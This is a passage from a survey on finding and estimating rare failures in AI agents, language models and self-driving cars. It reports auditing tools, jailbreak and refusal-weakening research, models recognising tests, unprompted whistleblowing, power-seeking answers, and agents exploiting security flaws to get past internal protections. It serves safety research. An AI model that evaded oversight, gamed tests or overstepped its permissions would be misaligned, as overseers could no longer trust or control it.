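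Training cars to choose those moments is hard because almost every moment of an ordinary drive is safe, and the network learns nothing about crashes from safe moments. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) removed the safe moments from the training data, so the network learned only from situations that could become dangerous. Michigan Engineering (2023) credits this method with making tests much cheaper.

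Feng and colleagues tested a real automated car against the trained traffic on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to add the simulated vehicles. They report that the trained traffic made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. This figure measures the reduction in driving needed to estimate the crash rate with the same precision, so it doesn't mean that the method finds 1,000 times as many kinds of failure. The gain may shrink if the car under test behaves differently from the stand-in model the researchers used to design the traffic. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) addresses this by adapting the traffic to the car.

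### Auditing agents

For a language model, the disturbances can be messages, documents and tool results, and another model can invent them. Anthropic released Petri, a tool that does this, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation to explore in a few sentences. An auditor model then writes the target model's standing instructions, makes up tools, plays the user and supplies the result of every tool call. If one approach fails, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. Finally, a judge model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception.

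In the first trial, on 14 models and 111 situations, some models tried to report wrongdoing they found in a fictional company's files, sometimes even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic then removed features of the situation one at a time. Models were much less likely to report anything if their instructions did not encourage them to act independently. Reporting also depended on whether the company's leaders were involved and how serious the wrongdoing was. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues) extended this kind of analysis to 12 features of a model's surroundings.

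Petri explores broadly, while a related tool, Bloom, measures how often one chosen behaviour appears. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe its four stages in *Bloom*: a model studies the behaviour, invents situations that might bring it out, acts them out with the target, and judges the transcripts. To check the tool, they used hidden instructions to give models ten quirks. Bloom distinguished the models with quirks from the ordinary model in nine of the ten cases. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often.

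The nonprofit lab Transluce helped develop investigator agents, models trained to write prompts that produce a chosen response. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agents succeeded on every request in a subset of a standard set of harmful requests, and caused false statements 85% of the time. These results show how easily a determined attacker could cause a failure, but they are weaker evidence about what happens with ordinary users.

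Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, looked for failures that ordinary users might cause. They searched for categories of question, such as questions in Chinese about family roles, instead of single prompts. For each category, one model wrote realistic questions, the target model answered them, and another model scored how badly the answers broke a principle such as "the assistant should not be racist". Across seven models and 12 principles, both of their search algorithms found worse categories than random sampling did with the same number of questions.

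Some of the failures came from combinations of conditions. A question about the future of technology was far more likely to produce claims of AI supremacy if it was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. A covering array could have included this three-way combination, but only if someone had thought to list language and format as conditions.

People still have to check what an auditing agent flags. In 2026, researchers ran 160 audits with Petri to look for code sabotage by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and found no clear case. In many of the flagged transcripts, the auditor had nudged the model towards sabotage.

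### Unsafe tool use that benchmarks miss

An agent can pass a fixed safety benchmark and still fail in situations that the benchmark leaves out. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, tried to measure this gap for three benchmarks, using four settings from each, such as email or online shopping. In many of their new test cases, the user just gives vague instructions or leaves the decisions to the agent, with no malicious intent.

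Their method, SafeAudit, works as follows:

1. A language model lists realistic series of tool calls and ways each could go wrong. For example, the agent might pick one of several matching contacts without asking, or pay an account whose number is out of date.
2. The model turns these into 500 test cases per setting, with different users and business contexts.
3. For each case in the existing benchmark, a model writes a rule that would prevent the failure. The researchers keep a small set of rules that together make every benchmark case safe.
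4. They add the rules to the agent's instructions one by one, and drop each new case as soon as the agent handles it safely. The uncovered rate is the share of new cases that are still unsafe at the end.

Across the 12 settings, this rate averaged 45% for GPT-4o-mini, 30% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 19% for Llama 3.1 8B. In one failure, the agent replied to the correct email about an invoice but took the payment link from a different thread. In 31 of 36 comparisons, SafeAudit had a higher uncovered rate than two simpler ways of generating cases.

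The uncovered rate does not measure the share of all unsafe patterns that a benchmark misses, because nobody knows how many there are. It also depends heavily on the agent. In five settings from one of the benchmarks, it averaged 9% for GPT-5 and 39% for Qwen3-32B, whereas a measure of the benchmark's gaps alone would be about the same for both. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low rate partly to its ability to apply the rules to new cases, so some of Qwen's failures probably reflect poor rule-following. A separate comparison of how, where and in what situation each failure occurred provides better evidence of real gaps. In most settings, more than half of the remaining failures did not match anything in the original benchmark.

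### Searching without a warning signal

A search needs some sign that it is getting closer to a failure. A lock with six ten-digit dials has a million settings, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 60 tries. For aircraft, the miss distance, or how close they came to each other, provides this kind of feedback. Without it, every run that doesn't end in failure gets the same penalty, and the search has little to guide it.

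Software failures often give no such warning. Claude Code's caching bug, for example, had no visible effect until a session had been idle for more than an hour. In the earlier example, three changes together made a flattering answer outscore a frank one. After each of the first two changes, the frank answer still won but by a smaller margin, so a search would have detected their effect only if it recorded the scores and not just the winner.

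Testers can sometimes build a signal that warns of failure before it happens. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) proposes risk fields, which provide information about danger throughout a drive instead of only at a crash. For the agent that might delete a database, a search could count how many safeguards a bad command gets past. This would help find failures caused by separate mistakes, but not those where one wrong label misleads both the reviewer and the approver.

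### Repeated failures

Once a search finds a failure, slight variations on it also score well. The 28 sequences in which only ACAS X failed came from just ten starting encounters. Lee and colleagues sorted the near-collisions from their main searches into groups by hand, and cite an automated method for grouping them.

Auditing tools are designed to produce varied tests from the start. Bloom has a diversity setting. At 0.2, a set of 50 tests contains ten distinct situations and four variations on each. SafeAudit lists general patterns before it writes any test cases, and it counts a failure as new only if the existing rules don't prevent it. This definition is practical because two failures that look different may need the same fix. However, none of these methods can show that a search has found every kind of failure. In SafeAudit's tests, the uncovered rate levelled off as the number of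 cases grew, but that may only mean that the generator had stopped producing new kinds of cases.

### Errors in the simulator and the judge

A search can also find failures that exist only in the simulation. Some of the ACAS X near-collisions involved a pilot who suddenly accelerated towards another aircraft. Real pilots would be even less likely to do this than the model assumed, because they receive earlier traffic alerts that the simulator left out. According to *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, traffic models trained on real driving also crash unrealistically often, because their data contain few dangerous moments. The paper's remedy is a program that detects conflicts and lets a dangerous manoeuvre go ahead only some of the time.

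A language model may notice that its surroundings are fake and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes more realistic situations and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible actions. Together, these changes reduced signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47%. But they also made opportunities for misbehaviour harder to notice, and some models missed them. A lower score could therefore mean that the test had become less effective.

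In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code. A model shown an audit beside a real transcript then mistook the audit for the real one 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. A rate of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. How often the tested models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly, so realism may matter less for some behaviours than for others.

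If the auditor makes up every tool result, the test also cannot reveal interaction failures that involve a bug in the real tool. Dish, an add-on for Petri's third version, runs the target inside the software that surrounds it in actual use, so the test includes at least some of that code.

When failures are rare, even an accurate judge can flag more harmless transcripts than real failures, as in random testing. A search can make this worse because it keeps looking for whatever the judge scores highly. Gupta and colleagues compared Bloom's best judge with human scores on 40 transcripts and found a correlation of 0.86. A second judge helps show how far a result depends on the first. When Chen and colleagues used one for GPT-4o-mini's email tasks, the uncovered rate fell from 56% to 46%.

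### Possible but of unknown frequency

Lee and colleagues started from encounters that were likely to end badly and then chose disturbances to make them worse, so the 18 near-collisions in 100 encounters do not mean that ACAS X fails 18% of the time. The search may also have missed a way to fail in the other 82 encounters.

Petri's scores have the same limitation. Anthropic says they are mainly useful for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on how many of the situations could bring out a given behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. Bloom reports a rate, but only over situations that it generated. The rate can also change with the model that acts out those situations. For one quirk, an exaggerated cheerfulness that grows during a conversation, the altered and ordinary models differed by about one point on a ten-point scale when GPT-5 acted out the situations, and by about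 six points when other models did.

Rahn and colleagues get closer to real use by training their question generator on public records of conversations. If a category makes up one query in 10,000 and causes a violation 20% of the time, it accounts for 20 violations per million queries. Feng and colleagues correct for the extra danger they add to the traffic, so their search can estimate the crash rate. Transluce has proposed a lower bound on how often a language model shows a rare behaviour, according to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. A lower bound can show that a failure is too common to accept, but not that it is rare enough.

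## Estimating the probability of failures not yet seen

To show that a failure is rare enough to accept, a developer has to estimate its probability, but n tests without a failure support only the 3/n upper bound. If one model fails once in 100,000 runs and another once in a billion, both will probably pass all of 10,000 tests.

Researchers have three main ways to tell such models apart with fewer runs. They can extrapolate a trend from the riskiest test cases, make the failure common in testing and then correct the estimate for that change, or divide the failure into stages that each occur fairly often.

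### Extending a trend from the riskiest queries

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a question that gets 9,999 refusals may get a harmful answer on the next attempt. Researchers at Anthropic call the chance that a particular query produces a chosen behaviour its elicitation probability. One query can have a thousand times the elicitation probability of another even if neither has ever produced the behaviour. For a specific harmful answer, researchers can calculate this probability with little computation, and without waiting for the model to write the answer, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to the answer's successive tokens.

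The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries and calculate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity, so that the highest of 1,000 counts as a one-in-1,000 query.
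4. Fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to rarer queries.

If the line has intercept c and slope k, the forecast is

highest score among n queries ≈ c + k × log n

Suppose, for example, that the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the line predicts the same proportional reduction with every further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would have a probability of about 1 in 32,000, and the riskiest of a million about 1 in 340.

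To test the method, the researchers had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They calculated how likely four Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

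A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to the whole sample instead of a line to the ten highest scores, did worse. Its average error was a factor of about 250, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so the line errs towards caution. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

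The riskiest query is only part of the danger, since many small probabilities add up:

probability of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure will produce at least one failure 63% of the time. The researchers forecast this combined risk too, and when they started from 1,000 queries, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

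Another of their tests is more relevant to interaction failures because it varied the model's standing instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants with different jobs and personalities. The researchers measured how likely each set was to make the model pick a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, in the cases where a forecast is most useful, when no instructions in the small sample had pushed the probability above one half.

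The forecast depends heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest, and a small sample may not reach the part of the distribution where the line fits. The forecast also assumes that later queries resemble the sample. The tests extended the line by a factor of 1,000 at most, and a product with billions of queries would require extending it much further.

### Making the failure common

Importance sampling replaces the original system with a modified one that fails often, then corrects for the modification. The driving tests that add hostile manoeuvres to ordinary traffic correct their crash rates in this way. For a language model, let p(y) be the probability that the original model writes the output y, and let q(y) be the probability that the modified model does. Adding up all the failing outputs gives

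probability of failure = sum of p(y) = sum of q(y) × [p(y) ÷ q(y)]

The second form is an average over the modified model's outputs. To calculate it, a tester runs the modified model, gives each failing output a weight of p(y) ÷ q(y) and every other output a weight of zero, and averages the weights. If the original model fails once in 10,000 runs, the modified model fails half the time, and the modification makes every failing output more likely by the same factor, then each failing output has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. If 50 of 100 runs fail, the average is 50 × 0.0002 ÷ 100 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's failure rate.

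The weights are rarely this even, because the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the original model is 10% more likely than the modified one to pick each of 100 tokens, the answer's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000.

Uneven weights distort the estimate most when a failure can happen in several ways. Suppose the original model can fail in two ways, each with a probability of 5 in 100,000. The modified model fails in the first way in half of its runs, but in the second way only once in a million runs. A test of 1,000 runs will almost certainly include only the first kind of failure, so the estimate will be about half the true value. About one test in 1,000 will include a failure of the second kind, and its weight of 50 will make the estimate about 500 times too high.

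Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error. For N runs of a modified model that fails with probability r,

relative variance = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

where χ² (chi-squared) measures how unevenly the modification has amplified the different ways to fail. In the example with two ways, χ² is about 125,000 and the relative variance is about 250,000/N. Plain sampling of the original model would give about 10,000/N. The modified model fails in half its runs, yet it needs 25 times as many runs as the original for the same precision. The tester may not notice, because the weights that do appear all look alike.

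### From single tokens to whole answers

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton applied importance sampling to the narrow problem of estimating how often a particular token would be a model's top choice for the next token, given randomly drawn inputs. The model's choice was deterministic for each input, so only the inputs were random.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled different answers to a fixed question. They made harmful answers common by shifting the model's internal activations in a direction that weakens refusals. To keep the importance weights from becoming too extreme, they could let the modified model write only the first few tokens and have the original write the rest, so that every later token has a probability ratio of exactly 1.

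Repeated sampling shows why estimating the probability of rare failures is useful. When sampled once per question, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions. When sampled 10,000 times per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Across five models, importance sampling matched the rates found by repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. At that probability, though, the 10,000 reference answers to a question contain only one harmful answer on average, so this comparison is the weakest check for the rare failures that most require the method.

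Angell and colleagues also found that the risk of a harmful answer depends heavily on how a question is worded. They estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia about once in a million attempts. For the riskiest of 25 innocent rewordings, the estimate was 19%, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk in use. The researchers got better results by combining importance sampling with extreme value theory, which let them predict the worst risks among 70% of their reworded questions from the estimated risks of the other 30%.

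This method needs examples of the failure for both steering and tuning, and these are hard to get if the failure almost never happens. Yang and colleagues avoid needing them by retraining a copy of the model with a signal that rewards progress towards the failure and a penalty for drifting too far from the original. The signal can reward just one necessary condition. If the failure is an agent gaining elevated permissions and then deleting data, the signal could reward delete commands alone. Runs without the permissions would count as zero in the final average, so they would waste computation but not bias the estimate.

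The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and on a Gemma 2 model with 2.6 billion. Most of the "failures" were harmless stand-ins, such as a particular word appearing in the next 10 to 50 tokens. They could calculate the true probabilities of these events accurately, even at one in a billion, by adding up the word's probability at each step of ordinary runs. In their most verifiable tests, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, including retraining.

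The table shows how many samples are needed for an estimate to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time. The results are for GPT-2 Small with outputs of ten tokens. The first row is an average over ten events, and the others show the rarest of five events of each kind.

| Event | Probability | Plain samples | Samples after retraining | Gain including retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
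| One word appears | Between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
| Three words appear in a set order | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three words appear in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |

The three-word events resemble interaction failures because no single word is enough to produce the event. They required more samples than the single-word events, even though the three-word events were much more common. When the words may come in any order, the retrained model has to make all six orders more likely, and if it neglects one, the weights become uneven as described above. For the other four any-order events, the method was less efficient than plain sampling. Those events had probabilities between 1 in 150 and 1 in 12,000, common enough to count directly, so the comparison is weak evidence about very rare combinations.

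### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Developers often have an earlier version of a model that fails more often, and they can use it to estimate the rate in the safer one. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, take the change that safety training made to a model's token probabilities, reverse it, and keep going in the same direction until failures are common. If a is the strength of this amplification and zero is the model before safety training, then

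log P(0) ≈ log P(a) − a × slope

The token probabilities of the failing outputs also give the slope, so one batch of runs is enough. For example, suppose the amplified model fails in 10% of runs at strength 4, and the rate falls tenfold with each step back. The earlier model, four steps back, then fails about once in 100,000 runs, and the safety-trained model, one step further, about once in a million.

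Thirty-seven of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates. The method worked for failures as rare as one in 100,000 with about 1,000 labelled runs, plus a scan that took less compute to choose the strength. In one task, the model had to write code that compares two secret values without leaking information through its running time, and it failed if it wrote an ordinary equality test. Reichherzer and colleagues also calculated importance-sampling estimates, which were more accurate for short expressions that could fail in only one way. For longer functions that could fail in several ways, extrapolation avoided some large errors, which is consistent with the problem of uneven weights.

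Pernice and Aranguri use a similar path between Qwen 3 4B and a version with its tendency to refuse removed. They measure the failure rate at several points along the path, fit a line to its logarithm, and extend the line to the original model. To test the method, they took harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times and tried to separate those it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would not. Their main result is a 30-fold reduction in runs on this task, which doesn't measure the accuracy of the estimated probabilities. Their method also beat importance sampling, but their version of importance sampling drew directly from the modified model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used to control the weights.

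### Dividing the failure into stages

A failure with a one-in-a-million chance may consist of six stages that each have a one-in-ten chance once the previous stage has occurred:

P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 given stage 1) × … × P(stage 6 given stage 5)

A tester can estimate the probability of a failure not yet seen by running a batch of simulations and ranking them by how close they came to failure. The tester keeps the closest tenth, makes many copies of them, gives the copies fresh random events, and runs them as the next batch. The tester repeats this until some runs fail. Engineers call the method multilevel splitting when they copy a process partway through, and subset simulation when they make small random changes to complete cases.

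The method saves runs because no stage has to produce a very rare event. With N runs in a batch, the relative variance of one stage's estimate is (1 − 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × N), or 9/N, and six stages add up to 54/N. A relative error of 10% requires a relative variance of 0.01, so each stage needs 5,400 runs and the whole estimate needs 32,400. Plain sampling needs about 100 ÷ P runs, or 100 million, for the same precision. In practice the saving is smaller, because copies of the same survivor tend to resemble each other.

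The tester also needs a way to measure how close a case is to failure. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns one from examples. A neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, and a score measures how near that list is to those of known failures. In a test with altered images of handwritten digits, a classifier was wrong about 0.40% of the time. A traditional version of subset simulation put the rate at 0.96%, and the new method's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller. But misclassifications this common are easy to count directly, which is how the researchers knew the true rate.

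They then estimated how often users would get Llama 3.1 8B to break its safety rules. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and the researchers multiplied these rates by an assumed share of users who attack the model, between one in 1,000 and one in ten, so the failures were rare mostly because of that assumption. The estimates were within 2.6% of the reference rates on average, though the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. For a different kind of attack, the error was about 42% until the researchers recalibrated the method with new examples.

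Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times too high. They offer no such guarantee against estimates that are too low, which are more dangerous.

Subset simulation can also work without access to a model's internals. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) looked for extremely long answers from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A program turned random numbers into prompts, and small changes to the numbers produced new prompts for each stage. As few as 200 evaluations were enough for an estimate. But the estimate is the probability of an extremely long answer to these artificial prompts, and it depends on which language model they used to construct the prompts. They warn that it does not measure how common the behaviour is in real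 use.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapted a related method from physics called path sampling. Instead of moving through stages, the program keeps revising a finished text. It cuts the text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours extreme texts. In the long run it visits each text y in proportion to

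p(y) × e^(b × score(y))

where the score measures how extreme the text is and b sets how strongly the program favours high scores. The researchers combine runs with different values of b, then reweight them to recover the original probabilities.

They used a tiny model trained on children's stories and estimated how often it would write something very hard to read. With about the same number of generated tokens, path sampling could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could. It also revealed an unexpected failure, in which the model repeated one syllable to form an enormous word. But the main results came from a single prompt, and the estimates for the rarest texts were probably accurate only to an order of magnitude. When Yang and colleagues tried path sampling on their single-word events, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. Path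 sampling revises one text at a time, so it can easily miss an isolated kind of failure.

### From one model to a whole system

Most of this research covers one model, often with a single prompt, and an event the researchers defined beforehand. A deployed system also contains tools, other agents and people, and its worst failure may be one that nobody has described. Some of the methods are better suited than others to such systems and failures.

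Extending a trend is least suitable for failures that need several conditions at once. In the earlier example of 40 unusual conditions, a sample of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of containing none of the 99 harmful triples. Its ten highest scores would then come from ordinary risks, and the line would forecast only those risks. The method could still work if each condition raised the risk a little, because runs with one or two of the conditions would score higher. It would fail for a sudden switch like the one in the reward-signal example.

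Importance sampling works well when engineers know the conditions and how often they occur. In the database example, a wrong label occurs in one task in 1,000 and an unusable backup in one in 100. A tester could force each of them to occur in half of the simulated tasks. Both would then be present in a quarter of the tasks, and each resulting loss would have a weight of

(0.001 ÷ 0.5) × (0.01 ÷ 0.5) = 0.00004

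A quarter of 0.00004 is one in 100,000, the same rate as in the fault tree. The simulation would also include any interaction between the two conditions that the fault tree left out. But as with fault injection, the tester still has to know how often the conditions occur together in use.

For conversations, Angell and colleagues propose calculating the weight by multiplying the ratios for all the model's replies. The user's probabilities cancel out because a simulated user responds in the same way to the same messages, whichever model wrote them. The same reasoning applies to tools and other agents if the tester modifies only one model. The researchers have not tested the formula, and the weights could become more uneven in long tasks, which contain many more tokens than the short answers in their experiments.

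Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying their extrapolation to a whole evaluation, so that the failure could be any outcome that a test can detect, even after many turns. This would avoid calculating weights. However, the extrapolation relies on a straight line that is only an empirical pattern, observed for single answers. The line could curve if a safeguard works only until an agent becomes persistent enough.

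Splitting suits cascades best because their stages are often visible. In a simulation of the San Francisco blackout, engineers could save the state of the city whenever the queue for remote assistance reached 50 requests. They could then restart from those saved states many times with different random events, and do the same at 100, 200 and 400 requests. If a tenth of the runs at each stage reached the next level, the probability of a queue of 400 would be one in 10,000. The engineers wouldn't need to know in advance which combination of outages, stopped cars and slow answers would cause it.

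The probabilities of the separate stages can also help show where a system stops recovering. If only a tenth of queues with 100 requests grow to 200, but nine-tenths of those grow to 400, the system usually stops recovering at around 200. A safeguard such as cancelling unnecessary requests would have to act before the queue gets that long. The same approach could be used for the number of agents that have accepted a false claim, or the number of requests that programs are resending to an overloaded service.

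To use splitting, engineers need a simulation that reproduces these interactions and a way to save and restore all the components at once. They can do this for agents in a sealed test environment, but not for a live website or a human reviewer. Like the searches described earlier, splitting also helps little when there is no sign that a failure is approaching, as with the wrong database label.

Engineers must define a failure before they can estimate its probability, but they don't have to name its cause. If they define it as lost customer data or a blocked fire engine, the estimate can include any cause the simulation can produce. Checking the estimate is harder. Yang and colleagues chose simple word events because realistic failures lack reliable reference probabilities, and the same will usually be true of failures in a whole system. The estimate will also omit any cause missing from the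 simulation, so there is good reason to compare it with estimates from real near misses.

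## Learning from staged release and near misses

Real use exposes a system to the causes of failure that a simulation leaves out, so a developer can give a new version to a small share of users first and watch what goes wrong. However, those users bear the failures.

### Use as a test

Suppose a product handles ten million runs a day and its developer sends 1% of them, or 100,000, to a new version. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs will appear about ten times a day, so the team will almost certainly see it on the first day. A failure that occurs once in a million runs will appear about once every ten days, and the team needs 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing it.

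The table also assumes that the team takes two days to notice the first failure and stop the release.

| Failure rate | Wait for a 95% chance of one failure, at 1% of runs | Further failures in two days, at 1% | Further failures in two days, at full release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 hours | 20 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 30 days | 0.2 | 20 |
| 1 in 100 million | 8 years | 0.002 | 0.2 |

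A staged release limits the harm that follows the first failure. While the team is still working out what happened, the small release causes a hundredth of the further harm that a full release would. Staging doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to reveal a failure, and a full release would probably expose a one-in-a-million failure within hours.

Frequent updates limit what a staged release can reveal, just as they limit testing. If a new version comes out every week, each version gets 700,000 runs at the 1% stage, which gives only an even chance of catching a one-in-a-million failure.

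Some interaction failures cannot appear when only 1% of copies run the new version, because they depend on how many copies run it. In the earlier example, a pool of remote assistants could clear 140 requests a minute. Suppose a fleet sends 80 requests a minute and new software doubles each car's requests. Installing it on 1% of the cars raises the total to 80.8, an increase too small to notice. A lasting queue forms only once more than 75% of the cars have it.

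### Keeping a failure small

Developers also use several measures to loosen the coupling between a fault and its consequences. One is a soak period, a planned wait at each stage before the release goes wider. It works if harm shows up before the wait ends. Philadelphia's police learned of Claude's false murder tip only after 81 days, so a month-long soak period could have ended without a complaint.

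Rollback means returning to the previous version. It can be quick, although OpenAI needed about a day to restore the older GPT-4o. Rollback restores only the software, so it does not recover a deleted database, reverse a payment or recall an email. The old version may also be unable to read data that the new version saved in a changed format.

A rate limit caps how often a system can do something. Limiting an agent to ten deleted records an hour gives its owner time to step in, whereas without a limit it could empty a database in seconds. But the limit has to count the records deleted by all agents together. If it applies to each agent separately, a thousand agents can delete 10,000 records an hour, and if it counts commands instead of records, a single command can remove a whole table.

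An automatic cut-off stops the system when some measurement crosses a threshold, as the exchange's five-second pause did in the Flash Crash. It is least useful against a trigger that affects all users at once. A fault that depends on the date could pass every stage of a release in autumn and then affect everyone at midnight on 29 February. The cut-off would act after the harm had reached every user, and rollback might not help because the previous version could have the same fault. Stopping can also be dangerous for some systems, such as a driverless taxi, which might stop in an unsafe place.

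### Agents that repair live systems

All these measures work better with a quick response, and some engineers want AI agents to provide it. Boris Tane, who has founded a company on this idea, argues that agents should be the first to respond when a live service has a problem. They would investigate alerts, fix what they could, and call a person only for new kinds of problems, with the evidence already collected. Developers would no longer have to get up at night for routine faults.

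The reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, answers that such agents will probably succeed in many cases but will one day meet a complex incident they cannot handle. Tane expects them to call a person at that point. Hochstein worries that they will instead attempt a repair and make things worse. People would then join late and have to understand both the original problem and everything the agents had changed, and they might even have to fight agents that keep attempting repairs. Hochstein points to an incident in which OpenAI's agents used previously unknown security flaws to get past internal protections, which no reasonable colleague would do.

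Hochstein offers a prediction without data, but both engineers could be right. Suppose a team has 1,000 incidents a year and people take an hour to fix each one, for 1,000 hours of disruption. An agent fixes 990 of them in five minutes each but makes the other ten worse, so that each lasts a day. Total disruption falls to about 320 hours, yet the team now has ten day-long outages where it had none. If the team tracked only average repair time, the agent would look like a great success. Limiting the agent to reversible actions and having it call a person after its first failed repair would keep much of the benefit and remove some of the danger.

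### Precursor analysis

A near miss is an event in which part of an accident sequence occurred but the harm did not. Most organisations that study near misses describe them and fix the cause. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also calculates how close each one came to an accident, through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. The programme started in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

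The programme looks for events that would have severely damaged a reactor's core if additional failures had occurred. According to the NRC, analysts map the failures that occurred onto the accident sequences in a risk model and calculate the probability of core damage given those failures. In general, an event counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

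Unit 1 of the South Texas Project lost its outside power supply on 24 July 2024. The reactor shut down automatically, and the emergency diesel generators and backup water pumps started. Hunter (2025) estimates in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* that this event had a four in a million chance of damaging the core.

The coding agent from the earlier fault tree shows how such a calculation works. Whatever failed in the near miss gets a failure probability of 1. Each safeguard that worked keeps its usual failure probability, here one in 100, because it might fail next time.

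| Near miss | Safeguards that did not fail | Probability of losing the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent makes a mistake and the reviewing model stops it | Reviewer, approver, backup | 1 in 1 million |
| The reviewing model misses the mistake and the approver stops it | Approver, backup | 1 in 10,000 |
| A wrong label misleads everyone and the backup restores the data | Backup | 1 in 100 |

Adding these values over time gives an estimate of the expected number of accidents. If there are 500 near misses of the kind in the top row in a year, 20 of the kind in the middle row and one wrong label, the sum is 0.0005 + 0.002 + 0.01 = 0.0125, or one loss in 80 years. The wrong label accounts for 80% of that total. A team that only counted near misses would have focused almost entirely on the agent's ordinary mistakes.

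The NRC's results are similarly lopsided. Hunter reports that American plants had 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. From 1969 to 2005, the programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* notes that only 262 passed the one-in-a-million threshold and three exceeded one in ten, including a fire at the Browns Ferry plant.

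The method also covers equipment that was broken when nobody needed it. Suppose the coding agent's backup is broken for 50 tasks before anyone notices, and each task has a one-in-1,000 chance of a wrong label. The chance of losing data in that time is about 5%, compared with 0.05% normally. Even if nothing visible happens, including this period would raise the year's total about fivefold.

Analysts check whether equipment outages overlapped, so the method suits interaction failures. In 1993, a diesel generator and a backup water pump failed together at the South Texas nuclear plant while another generator was out for maintenance. In May 2024, an operator at Watts Bar 2 mistakenly closed a valve in one cooling system while the other was out for planned work. The operator reopened it four minutes later, and the analysts judged the risk too low for the event to count as a precursor.

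Precursor analysis, like multilevel splitting, starts from a state partway to failure, but that state comes from a real event instead of a simulator. Analysts still use a model to estimate the chance of failure from there, so an event on a path that the model leaves out will look harmless. The total also depends on very few events, so Hunter's finding of no significant trend in it over ten years is only weak evidence that the risk stayed the same.

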